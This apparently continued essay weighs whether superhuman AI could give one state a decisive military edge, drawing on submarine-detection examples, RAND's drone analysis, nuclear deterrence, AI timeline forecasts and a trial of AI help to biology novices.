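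Pruet and colleagues accept that specialised models are already changing warfare, but suggest that general models may have the greatest potential to transform security. They point out that general advances have often mattered more than particular weapons. For example, the marine chronometer, a clock for finding longitude at sea, let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. The claim suits OpenAI's business, though Pruet had made a related argument three months earlier with colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warned that America's planned defence programme could not by itself meet threats from AI.

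The OpenAI paper's main example is submarine detection. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made progress that would have taken about a century at the old rate. The United States is planning 12 Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one's first patrol, the science would already be 50 years beyond what people would have expected at the end of its service life. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and the paper doesn't show that AI will produce a tenfold gain. Pruet and colleagues do identify a possible route, in which AI discovers materials for more sensitive magnetic detectors, but they had found no confirmed breakthrough.

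A slightly better model could be much more useful if it can see one step further ahead. Moving supplies to a new route, for example, might look sensible for five steps and turn out badly at the sixth. Someone who can see six steps ahead could set this trap for a planner who can see only five. But war is much harder to predict than a board game. If a planner predicts each step correctly 90 percent of the time, a ten-step forecast will be entirely right only about 35 percent of the time, so looking further ahead might add little.

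Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told interviewers that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on "the assimilation process", and compared an army that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. His view is close to the adoption theory of Horowitz, whom they also interviewed. Danzig still thinks armed forces should not wait. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that the Defense Department already knew about AI and now needed "to get out of bed".

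### RAND on cheap drones and spreading weapons

More advanced AI might make quantity more important than quality. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the research organisation RAND assessed four contests. The MIT Security Studies Program lists them as quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and cyber offence versus cyber defence.

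ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes the first contest, in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones. The result comes from a model that dates from the First World War. In its best-known version, a force's strength is each unit's effectiveness multiplied by the square of the number of units. A side with three times as many drones therefore wins unless each enemy drone is more than nine times as effective. The model assumes every drone can attack every enemy drone, which fits an open battle between swarms better than a hunt for hidden trucks.

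If AI lets a few people control thousands of drones, a side with good-enough software and large factories could beat one with better software but fewer drones. If a losing state lacks large factories, a better AI model would not quickly give it any.

RAND also published a collection of essays on the race to AGI. According to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), its contributors considered whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of destruction. The first outcome would leave weaker states at the mercy of the country leading the race, while the second would give them new ways to threaten it.

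### Factories, submarines and stolen models

A superintelligent system might design a weapon in an afternoon, but an army would still have to test and mass-produce it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the example of Golden Dome, the missile shield planned by the Trump administration. The administration estimates that construction will take three years, which the essay considers optimistic. That would give a rival time to build more warheads, sabotage the shield or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to speed up production, but this assumes that AI solves robotics first.

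Nuclear weapons may also keep a leader in AI from using its advantage. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a state could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent in three ways. It could destroy every weapon at once, cut the communications needed to order a launch, or intercept the missiles.

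Destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons is very hard because some are on submarines. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors to find submarines, but the other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys.

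The attacker also has to find nearly all of a rival's submarines. If the rival had eight at sea and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one survived. Even at 99 percent, the chance would be about one in 13, and a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Few leaders would want to take that risk, particularly if their only assurance came from an AI system they could not check.

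Winter-Levy cited a study's judgement that missile submarines would remain reliable for at least 20 years. In Pruet and colleagues' example, science would make 20 years of progress in two years. Lalwani accepted that very rapid progress could change the conclusion, because the other side might have no time to respond. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undo deterrence. In a commentary, LawAI, a legal research institute, said Aschenbrenner could be right about this but was unsure.

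Nuclear deterrence protects only countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them on their behalf. Russia could be far behind in AI and still deter an invasion, though its warheads would not help its soldiers advance in Ukraine. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so an opponent's decisive lead in AI would put it in much greater danger.

A rival might also attack the leader's AI projects before they succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of such attacks, which range from hacking to missile strikes on data centres, to discourage any state from trying to dominate the others. Pruet and colleagues explain that the trailing state loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but that an attack may look safer if they arrive suddenly and decisively. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage,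 deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone and would be dangerously unstable.

Theft might be easier than sabotage. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their methods. If so, a lead based on secret algorithms would not last, though a thief would still need enough chips to use them.

The last objection is that AI's effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), though they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. On this view, hacking should improve faster than campaign planning. The argument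 about organisational change is perhaps weakest for a country fighting for survival, which may change its institutions in months rather than years.

### The November 2026 forecast

The decisive-advantage argument matters for present wars only if the AI it describes arrives before they end. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

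These forecasts have moved a lot. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to 75 percent. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their dates in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, who then had the shortest timeline in the group, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

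The main reason for November's change was an estimate by the research group METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that scores on the company's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of this acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times what it was before. The most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4 percent.

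Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. If AI still accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration, AI alone would have raised the rate to between 1.08 and 2.5 times its earlier level. METR removed from the public report its evidence for the view that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Most of the tests in the index have checkable answers, so the speed-up may be smaller in open-ended work.

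Even if the forecast is right, an AI that improves other AI would not immediately produce better missiles. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives in late 2027, its successors take a year to design a new missile defence, and construction takes another three years. The defence would be ready in late 2031. New hacking tools or drone software could reach soldiers within weeks, so if the war in Ukraine is still going on in 2028, faster AI research would probably affect it first through software.

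It is also unclear who would have that software. Lifland and colleagues, the forecasters who expect the fastest progress, think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. They therefore doubt that the leader could keep its advantage to itself.

### Biological weapons research

Aschenbrenner suggests that North Korea's biological weapons programme may be limited mainly by how few top scientists it has, and that AI could remove this limit. A weak state might then be able to threaten a much stronger one. But making such a weapon also takes practical laboratory skill, which better instructions alone do not provide.

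In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial could have missed a small benefit, and the result may not apply to a government's trained scientists or to the much stronger models of late 2026.

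Developers have since become more worried. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower risk threshold, for known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that the tests behind such judgements would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Anthropic was assessing the risk from its own products, and its judgements do not show that anyone has used a model to make a weapon.

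Even a working biological weapon might not help a losing army. An infectious disease can spread to the attacker's own troops and civilians, and using one could bring new enemies into the war. A desperate government might value the weapon more as a way to deter invasion. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme decades before AI could help, so a state with enough money and trained scientists may not need a frontier model.

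### What would count as evidence

Interviews can show what experienced officials worry about and where their organisations get stuck. Pruet and colleagues' interviewees knew both subjects well, but they all came from American institutions, and the paper doesn't report how many held each view. Their agreement that AI will matter is weak evidence about which models will matter, especially because none of them has seen a war fought with superintelligence.

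Forecasts are more useful when they include dates. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and no one has deliberately slowed development, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about the timing. If other companies' records show the same acceleration as Anthropic's, and METR can publish the evidence behind its estimate, the first step of the argument will look much stronger.

Evidence on the later steps must come from outside AI companies. The argument would be much stronger if AI cut the time needed to turn a new idea into a working sensor or missile from years to months, or if a detector designed by AI repeatedly tracked submarines whose crews were trying to hide. It would be weaker if AI research became largely automatic while weapons took as long as ever to test and build, or if armies kept defeating new weapons with cheap countermeasures.

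The United States had the best AI models but failed to win its air war against Iran, which is weak evidence against the claim that a lead in AI is enough to win a war. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that his argument is about much more capable AI. A better test would be a war in which only one side had AI that had already transformed weapons research.
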